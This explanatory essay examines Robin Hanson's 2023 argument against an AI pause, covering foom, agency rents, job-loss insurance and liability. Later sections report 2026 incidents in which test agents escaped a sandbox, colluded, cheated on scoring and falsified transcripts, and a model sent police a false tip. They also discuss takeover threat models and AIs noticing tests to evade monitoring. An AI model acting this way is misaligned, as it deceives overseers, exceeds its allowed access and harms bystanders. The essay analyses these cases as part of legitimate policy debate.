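# Robin Hanson's "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" and the argument that AI worry is fear of drifting descendants

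## The essay, its author and the debate it entered

*What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* is an essay by the American economist Robin Hanson. The online magazine Quillette published it on 14 April 2023, a few weeks after thousands of people had signed a call to pause the training of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Hanson goes through the common fears about AI, from those he finds most reasonable to those he finds most overwrought, and concludes that a pause would be a mistake. That month, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued more broadly that most fear of AI is really fear of the future, because our human descendants would also come to hold values unlike ours.

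The essay has little about descendants, which may surprise readers who come to it from the blog post. Most of it is economics, followed by an argument against a sudden AI takeover.

### Hanson before 2023

Hanson was a professional AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, as he recalled in a second Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He then turned to economics, which he teaches at George Mason University. His book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy of "ems", which are computer emulations of particular human brains and would be easy to copy and speed up. He once shared a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In 2008 the two debated at length whether one AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, which Yudkowsky thought possible and Hanson still doubts.

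His reluctance to act early on AI risk also predates ChatGPT. In September 2019 he told the forecasting group AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into the problem, because people would know more later and the resources had other uses in the meantime. In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) returned to the question and complained that the people working on AI risk had stopped engaging with him years before. The forum post *Robin Hanson asks Why Not Wait On AI Risk* quotes a passage from it that contains an early version of his later argument. There he compares worries about AI to worries about letting too many foreigners into a society, or about letting the young question inherited traditions, and he sees the trouble as change in general more than AI.

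### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Both are large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it, and they made many people feel that human-level AI was much closer.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, responded with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, publicly and verifiably, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules that independent auditors could check. Hanson put the number of signatories at ten thousand, while the institute counted 27,565 by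 5 May.

Hanson describes the letter as a demand for a six-month moratorium "on AI research progress", which is too broad. The signatories said explicitly that they wanted to pause only the race to ever-larger models, not AI development in general, and they wanted research on making existing systems safer and more accurate to continue. Hanson also writes that they worried most about AIs getting "out of control". They did raise that worry, but they also raised propaganda and the automation of jobs, which Hanson discusses as separate fears.

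Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In an essay that TIME published on 29 March, he said a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He worried about what would happen after AI became smarter than humans, and he doubted that a laboratory would know when it was crossing the critical line. He wanted a complete, worldwide shutdown with no end date, because he expected building a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions to kill everyone on Earth.

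In his opening paragraphs, Hanson mentions a request to stop one class of training runs for six months and a very different request to end the research indefinitely. He then mostly argues against the second.

### Four terms

*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI's goals and behavior match what its makers or humanity want. Suppose a company tells an AI to clear its backlog of customer complaints, and the AI marks every complaint as solved without reading any. The AI is misaligned because it cleared the backlog, which the company measured, without helping the customers. Hanson distrusts the word, and wrote in his August Quillette essay that people who insist on fully aligned AIs mean ones that are "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". The signatories of the pause letter used it more mildly, for a quality that developers could increase in today's systems.

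*Foom* is a scenario in which one AI system improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world combined. For example, a small firm's AI might find a better way to write its own code, use that improvement to find a better one still, and within days outmatch every rival firm and every government. The exact number of days matters less than the imbalance in power. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a forum reply, quotes Hanson's March 2023 description, in which the system goes from "tiny compared to the world economy" to more powerful than everything else combined, including all other AIs.

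*Value drift* is a change in a population's values over generations that earlier generations did not choose and might not endorse. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature. Hardly anyone in modern Greece would agree, and the ancient Athenians did not choose that change. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses this case to test Hanson's argument, since it is unclear whether Aristotle would be horrified or persuaded if he could hear the reasons for the modern view.

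Hanson opens his Quillette essay with the idea of *othering*, which he uses to mean treating a group with suspicion or hostility because it seems different. Villagers who refuse to trade with newcomers only because of their odd accents are othering them. He thinks people other AIs partly out of prejudice against "a metal mind" and partly out of fear of change, which grows when nobody knows what future AIs will be like.

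### The essay in its own order

Hanson first sketches the future he thinks likeliest, which he calls "lawful capitalism". Many organizations supply many competing AIs, and change is fast but mostly gradual. Then he takes up the fears, roughly in this order:

1. AIs with the wrong values. Hanson thinks the organizations that make AIs, and their customers, roughly choose those values and pay for most of the mistakes. Where outsiders might suffer more, he would extend liability law.
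2. Existing troubles getting worse, such as pollution, inequality and police surveillance. AI could strengthen the people causing these problems or the people trying to solve them, and he does not see it as the root of any of them.
3. Endless change that takes civilization somewhere we would not want to be. Stopping or centrally controlling change "may be a proposal worth considering", he allows, but here too he denies that AI is the fundamental problem.
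4. More persuasive advertising and propaganda. Professional persuaders already outmatch any individual, and people cope by listening to several rival ones.
5. A sudden loss of most jobs to AI. Most people own neither AIs nor the hardware, energy and land that AIs need, and without enough charity most humans might starve. Hanson proposes a special kind of insurance.
6. A violent AI revolution. In the mild version AIs take only their own freedom. In the "grabbier" one a coalition of AIs and their allies seizes other property too, and most humans may die. He expects the threat of punishment, and the fear of becoming the next victim, to deter AIs much as they deter people.
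7. A peaceful loss of position, in which AIs grow richer than humans and end up running civilization. This could also happen within a single human lifetime, if an AI economy grows much faster than ours.
8. Foom.

Before discussing foom, Hanson considers ems, or emulated humans. If ems stay cheaper than other AIs for many important tasks, several of these fears weaken, at least for readers who regard an em as human. Hanson does, but he admits that others may not.

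The ranking is looser than he promises in his introduction. He describes sudden mass unemployment as likely enough to deserve attention, yet lists it after propaganda, which hardly seems to trouble him. The list runs from the mundane to the dramatic, not from the probable to the improbable. He does commit to a number for foom, "much less than one percent", in a passage that *Linkpost: What Are Reasonable AI Fears? by Robin Hanson, 2023* reproduces on LessWrong, a forum where many AI-risk writers publish. Hanson had polled his 77,000 Twitter followers, and he reports that foom was the main AI fear of most who answered. One commenter on the linkpost suspected that many of them also had slower takeovers in mind. If so, refuting foom would not address all of their worry.

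Another commenter asked, about the third fear, what the fundamental problem is if not AI. The commenter said that the largest risks to humanity seem to come from new technologies, and that AI is the largest of those risks. The essay covers the point in a single short paragraph. Hanson answers more fully in the blog post of the same month, where he identifies the fundamental problem as cultural change itself.

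### The case against a moratorium

The essay's subtitle refers to "some valid concerns" but describes an AI moratorium as "misguided". Hanson opposes a moratorium largely because he thinks it is better to wait and deal with problems once someone can describe them concretely. In April 2023, he judged AIs too weak to do serious harm, and he thought people knew next to nothing about how future AIs would be built or used.

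Hanson had made the same point in March with a comparison to the year 1500, when nobody could have done much to prepare for controlling the organizations and weapons of the twentieth century. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* agrees that control is hard and that present knowledge of how to control AI is poor. But it objects that people in 1500 were not a decade or two away from building something smarter than any team of geniuses, which would probably wipe them out if they failed to control it. Hanson doubts that anyone today is in that position either, so his comparison persuades only people who already share his doubt.

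A commenter on the LessWrong linkpost complained that Hanson never tells his readers why his opponents refuse to wait. Yudkowsky argues that humanity may get only one "critical try" at controlling a superhuman AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that systems built in today's standard way are predictably misaligned, so part of the problem is already visible. The complaint seems fair. Waiting is a good policy if problems arrive in steps small enough to learn from, and Hanson is confident they will because he expects gradual progress and argues against foom. A reader who gives foom a ten percent chance will find much less reason in the essay to wait.

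Hanson's other objection to a pause is the harm it would do, which he explains more fully elsewhere. In the August essay he blames fear for holding back nuclear energy and genetic engineering, and thinks the world would be better overall without that restraint, even with a few more accidents. Six months without larger training runs would do little harm by comparison. But he expects one stop to lead to another, and in the April blog post he imagines the public voting to halt this change, then the next big one, until progress ends altogether. He supports this political prediction mainly with the history of nuclear power and genetic engineering.

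Hanson proposed legal liability as an alternative to a pause. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Foom Liability*, he reasons that for every extinction by foom there should be many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. If the law made owners pay for near misses, and pay more for closer ones, they would work hard to avoid the worst case too. The pause letter's signatories also called for liability for AI-caused harm, so on this point they and Hanson are closer than the rest of the essay suggests.

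### His other texts of 2023

The Quillette essay appeared in the middle of a run of pieces, and some claims now attributed to it come from the others.

Hanson (2023) restated his position in *AI risk, again*, posted on 3 March, before the pause letter, because his Twitter feed was full of people calling the release of language models irresponsible. The post gives the growth forecast behind his calm. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. If past trends continue, Hanson expects a transition of roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries, after which the economy may double every few months or faster, most likely because of AI. He thinks a decade is long enough for ordinary testing to catch alignment problems. The careful definition of foom quoted above also comes from this post.

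Hanson states the drift thesis most fully in his April blog post, *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear*. He argues that even without AI, our descendants would have values very different from ours, perhaps soon enough for us to meet them and come into conflict. He had published the post by 15 April, when he added a reference to the new Quillette essay.

Hanson repeated the main points of that post when he appeared on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast whose earlier interview with Yudkowsky had badly frightened its hosts. *A strange and interesting podcast on AI, AI Doom, and the future* (2023), a blog entry of 17 April, reprints the show notes, according to which Hanson also thinks that a civil war among many AIs is more likely than rule by a single AI, and that regulation of AI is a greater threat than AI itself.

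Hanson also discussed the disagreement with others in recorded conversations, and afterwards tried to say in one sentence what divided them. His answer, which Carlsmith quotes, was that "some of us 'other' the AIs more". Hanson starts the Quillette essay with othering, then spends most of it answering particular fears on economic grounds. After the conversations, othering had become his best single explanation of why people disagree about AI risk.

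The last of these pieces, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, appeared in August, after many prominent people had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hanson responded with a stronger claim than in his April post, which compared AIs with our descendants. He now argues that AIs literally are our descendants, because most of what shapes human behavior now passes through culture rather than DNA, and people are building AIs out of that culture. If he is right, hostility toward AIs would be what he calls "a huge evolutionary mistake" even if they turned out to be very strange.

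## The orderly AI economy Hanson expects, and the fears he grants

Hanson bases his forecast of lawful capitalism on economic history. In the Quillette essay, he argues that most innovation has come in small steps. Even the industrial revolution, though fast, had few single inventions that changed everything at once. He adds that for at least a century, most change has also been peaceful and lawful. He expects AI to follow the same pattern.

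Because rival AIs would have similar abilities, customers could switch suppliers, and suppliers would compete to offer AIs that behave civilly and do what customers want. Makers and customers would see an AI's values in its everyday behavior, and could check them by putting it in unusual situations. They would have reason to keep testing because they would bear most of the harm from failures.

In his 2022 post on waiting, Hanson gives the example of a taxi firm that hires an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stops sending cars to where passengers are standing, the firm soon notices and replaces it. An AI that ran the whole firm and stopped answering to investors would be harder to deal with, as would one that ran an army and ignored its government. Either could do a lot of damage before its owners cut off its supplies. Hanson treats these cases as coups, which firms and armies already know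 how to guard against. He also thinks they are mostly the owner's problem: "I'm not especially threatened by your losing control of yours." Where bystanders could be hurt, as with cars, planes and nuclear plants, he would rely on liability insurance.

Commenters on the LessWrong linkpost disagreed about whether makers can "roughly choose" an AI's values. One called this the crux of the dispute and thought current technology was nowhere near allowing it. Another answered that GPT-4 clearly behaved as its makers wanted, especially compared with the raw model before OpenAI trained it on human feedback. The second commenter had the better case for everyday use. But Hanson also needs the chosen values to hold up in situations that nobody tested, and GPT-4's everyday behavior is weak evidence that they would.

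### A sudden loss of wages

Hanson divides the world into three groups: the AIs, the people who own AIs or what AIs need (hardware, energy, patents, land), and everyone else. He assumes all three save at similar rates and lose similar shares to theft. As AIs become more valuable, more income goes to the AIs and the owners, so their wealth grows faster. Everyone else falls behind in relative terms, though they could still get richer if the change were slow and wages held up. If the change were sudden, most of them would lose their one valuable asset, the ability to earn a wage.

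A hypothetical worker earns $40,000 a year and has $20,000 in savings. If she loses her job to AI and nobody else will hire her, her savings last six months at her old standard of living. Someone who owns $1 million worth of data centers loses nothing and probably gains.

Hanson's remedy is "robots-took-most-jobs insurance", which workers or their benefactors would buy in advance. It needs a precise trigger, and he suggests a fall in labor force participation from above 35 percent to below 10 percent in under ten years, before some set date. A fund buys stocks, bonds and real estate from around the world and splits each share into two claims. One claim becomes the full share if the trigger occurs by the date, and the other does if it doesn't. Together the claims are always worth one share, so whoever splits a share takes no risk.

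Suppose a share costs $100, buyers put the chance of the trigger at 5 percent, and they expect the share to keep its value either way. Ignoring interest, the first claim sells for about $5 and the second for about $95. The worker spends $1,000 a year on the first kind for ten years and ends up with 2,000 claims. If AI then takes most jobs, she owns 2,000 shares worth $200,000, or five years of her old wage. If the date passes without the trigger, her claims are worthless, and the investors who paid $95 for the other claims hold shares worth $100.

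Hanson prefers this insurance to a basic income funded by local taxes on AI, because the AI economy might be concentrated in a few places and leave other governments with little to tax. The insurance would instead pay from a global portfolio. He also thinks it is cheap, and estimates that covering a $30,000 wage against a 1 percent yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. But that premium would cover only one year's lost wages. Replacing the wage permanently would take $600,000 of capital at a 5 percent return, so the fair premium would be $6,000 a year. The gap would shrink if returns soared in an AI economy, which Hanson thinks plausible.

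The insurance also works only if courts still enforce a former worker's claim on the world's assets after she has lost all her bargaining power. Hanson thinks they would, for the same reasons he doubts AIs would seize everything.

### Mild and grabby revolutions

Hanson argues that the mild revolution, in which AIs seize only their own freedom, would cost humans little. AIs are easy to copy, so their numbers would grow until an AI's wage barely covered the cost of running it. Owning an AI as a slave would then earn almost no profit, and humans could live well off other assets. Free AIs might also work better. Hanson thinks the main danger is that frightened humans will refuse to free AIs that could plausibly resent being enslaved.

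The "grabby" revolution, in which AIs and their allies seize other property too, is much worse, but Hanson does not think this danger is special to AI. He points out that working adults could kill all the retirees today and take their savings, but don't. Some people attribute this restraint to altruism and moral principle, and worry that AIs would have neither. Hanson replies that AIs would be built to think roughly like humans because they have to fit into jobs that humans now do. He puts more weight on a second reply, that altruism was never the main restraint. He says economists think people obey the law mostly because they fear punishment and disapproval. Would-be plunderers also have to worry that a first revolution would make it easier for others to plunder them in a second.

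The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo criticized this reasoning in a 2022 comment on Hanson's post about waiting. Hanson had treated coups as a familiar risk that existing safeguards and insurance can handle. Kokotajlo objected that many people who expect gradual progress still fear AI coups, and that Hanson had not said which of their premises was wrong. He noted that European powers fought one another constantly but still divided up Africa more or less peacefully. He also imagined a Native American prophet who expected the laws that Europeans kept among themselves to protect his people too. In the same way, rival AIs could compete fiercely and still agree to cut humans out.

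The reply to Kokotajlo was that humans did not start out as servants in a society run by horses, whereas AIs will start out in ours, each working for someone. Kokotajlo then imagined an island, Atlantis, that hires European craftsmen, then managers and finally researchers, but forbids its own people by law to learn how any of the new technology works. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the islanders a hundred to one and run the entire economy. He thought the islanders would have lost their power long before that, even if each step had been gradual and voluntary.

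This is a serious problem for the argument from sequels. Fear of the next revolution restrains a coalition only if its members can't be sure who the next victim will be. If there is an obvious line between AIs and humans, an AI that joins a revolution against humans has less reason to fear being next. Hanson has to answer that the line won't be obvious, because AIs will differ from one another and be tied to different owners, customers and firms. That may be true, but it is a prediction about AIs that the history of human revolutions can't settle.

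### Agency rents and the dispute with Christiano

AIs could also gain more wealth and power than humans without breaking any laws. They may be more patient, more productive, or better protected from theft. They may also collect *agency rents*, the gains an agent gets beyond its market pay because its employer cannot fully watch or judge its work. A manager of a distant branch office can award himself comforts that the owner never hears about, and an AI doing work that no human can follow could do the same. Humans might then live comfortably but no longer run civilization. Hanson says many critics find that unacceptable even if the AIs earned their position fairly, and he plainly minds it less.

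Hanson thinks ems would ease these fears because much of the wealth and many of the top jobs might then go to minds he regards as human. But he says only that ems would "plausibly" stay cheaper than other AIs, and a commenter on the LessWrong linkpost objected that plausibility isn't enough to make a fear irrational when the stakes are this high. Timing also weakens his case, since companies already sell AIs that do skilled work and nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

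Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2019 that humans could lose control through agency problems, without foom. Machine learning is good at goals that people can measure quickly, such as getting Bob to vote for Alice. It is much worse at helping Bob work out whether a win for Alice would bring about the society he wants. Christiano feared that as AIs took over more of the economy, the measurable goals would diverge from what people care about. Companies would make profits by manipulating customers, and police would reduce complaints by creating a false sense of security. Some systems would come to seek influence for its own sake, and would spread because they could game any test. Eventually, so many systems might fail together that humans could not recover.

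Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) draws on economists' research on principals (people who hire) and agents (those they hire). He finds it plausible that the losses agents cause grow roughly in proportion to the value of their work. Suppose a human manager produces 100 for an owner and wastes or pockets 10, while an AI produces 200 and wastes or pockets 20. The owner gets 90 from the manager and 180 from the AI. The AI would have to waste or pocket more than 110 to leave the owner worse off. Hanson knows of nothing in a large literature to suggest that smarter agents cause such losses. The agents in its models are usually perfectly rational, yet they earn only modest rents (gains beyond what they could get elsewhere). He also suspects that a twelve-year-old king or queen would do better with more capable advisers.

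But those models usually also assume an employer who can work out how the agent will respond to a contract, and courts that will enforce it. Hanson's young monarch has a real counterpart in Edward V of England, who was twelve in 1483 when his uncle Richard, who was governing on his behalf, took the throne. One case doesn't refute the research, but Edward's problem was that nobody could hold Richard to the terms of his job.

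Critics can also use Hanson's own summary of agency problems. He writes that these problems get worse when agents can hide more of what they know and do, are harder to replace, or can coordinate more easily. So intelligence could be harmless in itself and still make things worse by helping AIs to hide and coordinate. A comment under the post describes an early experiment on this by S. Phelps and R. Ranson (2023). In a simple online shopping task, agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode the goals of the person they were working for. The stronger GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training, while GPT-3.5 responded in more varied ways to how much the other side knew. The experiment doesn't show that smarter agents are worse, and the models it tested are now old.

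Christiano has since become more alarmed. In November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano opened by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover he meant that AIs pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He put the risk of takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview, he put the chance that AI capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year at one in three, if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The second number is higher because an AI could have that power and never use it.

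These are one expert's estimates, and they now involve AIs rapidly speeding up AI research, which brings Christiano closer to foom than he was in 2019. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he expects a rebellious AI to recruit human allies and to confuse the public about who is to blame. This bears directly on Hanson's trust in law, because deterrence works badly when people can't agree on whom to punish.

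### What happened when AIs misbehaved in 2026

The economy Hanson expects depends on makers who watch their AIs closely and pay for most of the failures. Both assumptions faced a hard test in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skill escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

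OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. Agents joined although they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked their own scores to gather information for the group. About 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents.

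Hiding and coordinating are two of the conditions Hanson said make agency problems worse. The incident also gives Kokotajlo some support, since nobody had asked these agents to form a coalition. But the agents all came from one company, were taking the same kind of test and had the same goal, so the incident doesn't show that the AIs of rival firms would unite against humans.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta considers the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control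 of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on these claims yet. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* said that the suit singled out one company over a challenge every major laboratory has identified.

Anthropic, a rival laboratory, had similar trouble. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how a misunderstanding with a testing partner left an evaluation connected to the internet, where some of Anthropic's models gained access to outsiders' systems. In October Anthropic reported that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness tip about a real unsolved murder during an automated test on 18 July. The tip went to spam and did little harm. But Anthropic discovered it only on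 28 September, in its own logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

So two leading makers failed to watch their AIs closely enough, even in tests they had set up themselves. Hanson had reasoned that makers would monitor AIs "in great detail" because monitoring costs little. But reading the records of thousands of agents is expensive, and Wijk and colleagues had to hand much of that work to other AIs that were often unreliable. Hanson also relies on testing AIs in unusual situations, but Christiano warned in his lectures that AIs can notice a test and change their behavior to suit it. The harm also spread beyond the makers and their customers to bystanders,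 Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police.

Hanson's liability proposal, which he designed for cases where outsiders get hurt, has held up better. He predicted that many near misses would accompany any true catastrophe, and many have since occurred. He also wanted strict liability, under which an owner pays for harm however careful it was, as the law already requires of people who use dynamite or keep tigers. That would greatly weaken OpenAI's defense. If every laboratory has the same problem, a court may struggle to decide what reasonable care would have been, but under strict liability it doesn't need to.

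In *Foom Liability*, Hanson gives a formula for the damages:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is what the owner pays and H is the harm to victims. M is a fixed positive amount, so the owner pays something even for a harmless incident. F is a multiplier greater than one, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. Seven of the signs concern the AI: it improves itself, acts as an agent, handles a wide range of tasks, deceives on purpose, changes its values greatly, fights its owners for control of itself, or steals from others. The eighth is negligent monitoring by the owner.

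With M at $1 million and F at 2, the bill for the false police tip would be $4 million if a court found that it did no measurable harm but involved an agent and deliberate deception. Negligent monitoring would double that to $8 million. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against both, the penalty would be about $400,000, roughly the value of the free computing credits that Wijk and colleagues estimate they used for their investigation. The final bill might be far larger, because a court could count violations differently and the state also wants any profits from the alleged practices.

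Other writers have since made similar proposals. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses and larger punitive damages. An essay in Noema explains why ordinary damages aren't enough. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no financial reason to prevent further harm. Charging companies for near misses helps because they are still able to pay.

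Hanson's formula works only if somebody finds out about the near miss. A company that must pay for every incident has a reason to report fewer of them, and if California's figures of 80 and 27 are right, OpenAI was already reporting selectively when the penalties were small. METR's suggestion would help. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings.

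The incidents also change the argument for waiting. Hanson argued in 2022 that knowing how a system works in detail has usually been the key to controlling it. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that most problems should wait until they "show themselves in a substantial form". Some now have, and investigators hold more than a thousand transcripts of AIs cheating, coordinating and hiding what they did, which is the kind of detail he wanted to wait for. By his own reasoning, anyone who took his advice to save resources for later now has good reason to start spending them.

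## Why Hanson thinks a sudden AI takeover is unlikely

Waiting for a problem to show itself works only if it does so while people can still act. In a foom it wouldn't, because one system would go from harmless to unstoppable before anyone had time to study it. Hanson therefore needs foom to be very unlikely, and he argues for this by breaking the scenario into steps and doubting each one. In the part of the essay that the LessWrong linkpost reproduces, the steps are roughly these:

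1. An AI that is trying to improve itself finds a way to do so far faster than any earlier method.
2. The method works across a very wide range of tasks, and keeps working through many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of improvement.
3. The project that owns the AI keeps the method secret, so rivals can't copy it.
4. The AI becomes an agent that acts on goals of its own, where before it was a tool.
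5. Its goals change radically while it grows.
6. Its owners, who are testing and monitoring a very profitable product, fail to notice.

Hanson puts the chance of the whole sequence at "much less than one percent." For the first three steps, he appeals to the history of technology. Very large jumps are rare, and so are technologies that improve abilities across the board. Powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are also rare, and a technology with all three features would be rarer still. For the remaining steps, he relies on how AI firms normally work. He sees no obvious reason why capable AIs would turn into agents or change their values, and he expects owners to watch them closely because failures cost money.

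### How far the steps depend on one another

The chance that all six steps happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on:

P(foom) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

Hanson gives no figures for the individual steps, so the ones here are invented. If each step has a 40 percent chance and none affects the others, the chance of all six is 0.4^6, or about 0.4 percent. If the first step still has a 40 percent chance, but each later one has an 80 percent chance once the steps before it have happened, the chance of all six is 0.4 × 0.8^5, or about 13 percent, roughly thirty times higher. To keep the total below 1 percent, the geometric mean of the six probabilities has to be below about 46 percent, even though each one assumes the earlier steps have happened.

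Some of the steps are clearly linked. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's linkpost of the essay, noted that big jumps and broad improvement look correlated, since an AI that could improve itself would probably make fast progress in general. A LessWrong commenter wanted to drop the change of goals, because an AI could have the wrong goals before it starts to grow. If each step has a 40 percent chance, dropping one of the six raises the combined probability from 0.4 percent to 1 percent. Hanson could answer that testers would have longer to find bad goals that were there from the start, so dropping one step makes another harder.

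Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, pressed Hanson on this in a two-hour debate in 2024. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira puts his own probability of doom at about 50 percent and Hanson's at below 1 percent. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* (2024), Shapira lists seven assumptions behind foom. His list leaves out secrecy, and adds that the AI stops serving its makers and that no other AI notices its power grab and opposes it. If each assumption independently had a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance of all seven being true would be less than 1 percent. Shapira called this a known trick, since anyone can make a claim look unlikely by splitting it into enough conditions. He argued that he could just as well list everything that must go right to prevent foom, such as excellent security at the laboratories and regulators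 who call a halt at the right moment.

That comparison isn't quite fair, because if every step on Hanson's list is necessary, foom fails if any one of them fails. People who doubt foom therefore don't need a whole list of safeguards to work. Hanson replied that if the steps tend to happen together, someone should name the underlying event that causes them all.

Shapira suggests that the AI's ability explains why its owners would fail to notice and control its growth. A system that had improved by orders of magnitude and had the wrong goals would probably have got past its monitors at some point. Hanson had already objected to this in 2023, in the comments under Shapira's *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. He wrote that an AI becomes superintelligent only after it fooms, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners missed its early growth and failed to control it. This seems logically right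 to me, and it limits how many of the later steps Shapira can treat as nearly automatic. Great ability would help an AI hide and hold off rivals late in the process, but at the start the AI is one product among many.

Another commenter thought owners could miss the early growth simply because laboratories had no good measure of which abilities were dangerous, and no automatic cut-off to stop a training run when a model crossed some threshold. Even with a cut-off, managers might look at a model that seemed well behaved and carry on. Hanson replied that businesses track revenue closely and would investigate if unhappy customers started leaving. But an AI planning a takeover would have no reason to drive customers away beforehand. Flaws in ordinary software can also go unnoticed for years. One participant in the thread recalled that Heartbleed, a security hole in an encryption library used across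 the internet, went unnoticed for about two years, and Log4Shell, a flaw in another common piece of software, for about seven.

### Many small innovations or one big one

Hanson's doubts about a sudden, secret breakthrough go back to his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. Hanson expected AI to advance through many small innovations by many teams. He thought a system's power came mostly from its content, the particular facts and skills it had accumulated, and much less from its architecture, the general design that organizes them. A translation program, for instance, needs thousands of idioms and exceptions that no single insight can supply. He also expected knowledge to leak, because researchers publish, change jobs and copy each other's products.

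After interviewing Hanson, Bergal (2019) highlighted his interest in "lumpiness", or how far progress comes in a few large jumps. Hanson doesn't deny that progress can be quick, but he writes in Quillette that "fast" has not meant "lumpy" in the industrial revolution or the computer age.

Hanson gives his most compressed version of the case in *The Age of Em*, in a passage reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In the scenario he describes, a small team starts foom by finding one big innovation in AI architecture and keeping it secret. Hanson says this reminds him of a comic-book super-villain plot, then gives fifteen reasons against it in a single paragraph. He argues, for example, that architecture had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research, that better algorithms seemed to follow from better hardware, and that most research progress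 doesn't come from a few geniuses. One reader complained that the works Hanson cites are much less conclusive than his flat assertions suggest, and Muehlhauser agreed.

Yudkowsky answers that a self-improving AI would differ from earlier inventions because it would be a product of intelligence that produces more intelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a paper included in the book of the debate, he treats this as a question of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability an AI gains by using its thinking ability to improve itself.

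Suppose each unit of improvement lets the AI find k further units. If k is 0.5, one unit leads to a half, then a quarter, and the total never passes 2. If k is 0.9, the total levels off at 10. If k is 1.1, the total has no ceiling, and the fiftieth round of reinvestment yields roughly 117 times the original gain. A small rise in k, from just below 1 to just above it, can therefore turn a modest gain into explosive growth. This weakens Hanson's appeal to the long record of small innovations, because a series of small steps could raise k above 1 without any one of them being a great discovery. But k may not stay constant. The easy improvements may run out, or each round may need experiments that take months however clever the AI is.

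Hanson and Yudkowsky both look to human evolution for evidence about k. Yudkowsky thinks fairly modest changes to the ape brain brought enormous gains in power, which suggests high returns. A commenter under Shapira's post cites Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* for the opposite conclusion, that humans pulled ahead by getting better at passing on knowledge, without finding a special algorithm for intelligence. Hanson agrees, and in the 2024 debate he called culture "humanity's superpower". He added that the spread of innovations usually matters more for growth than their invention.

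Shapira used that last point against Hanson. An idea can spread inside one giant AI in under a millisecond, so if spreading is the bottleneck, such an AI should grow very fast. I think this is Shapira's best argument in the debate. Hanson's answer, from his March 2023 post, is that a huge AI would have huge problems coordinating its own parts, as large firms do. The analogy with firms is doubtful, though, because training adjusts every part of a neural network toward a single objective, and no manager can do that to a workforce.

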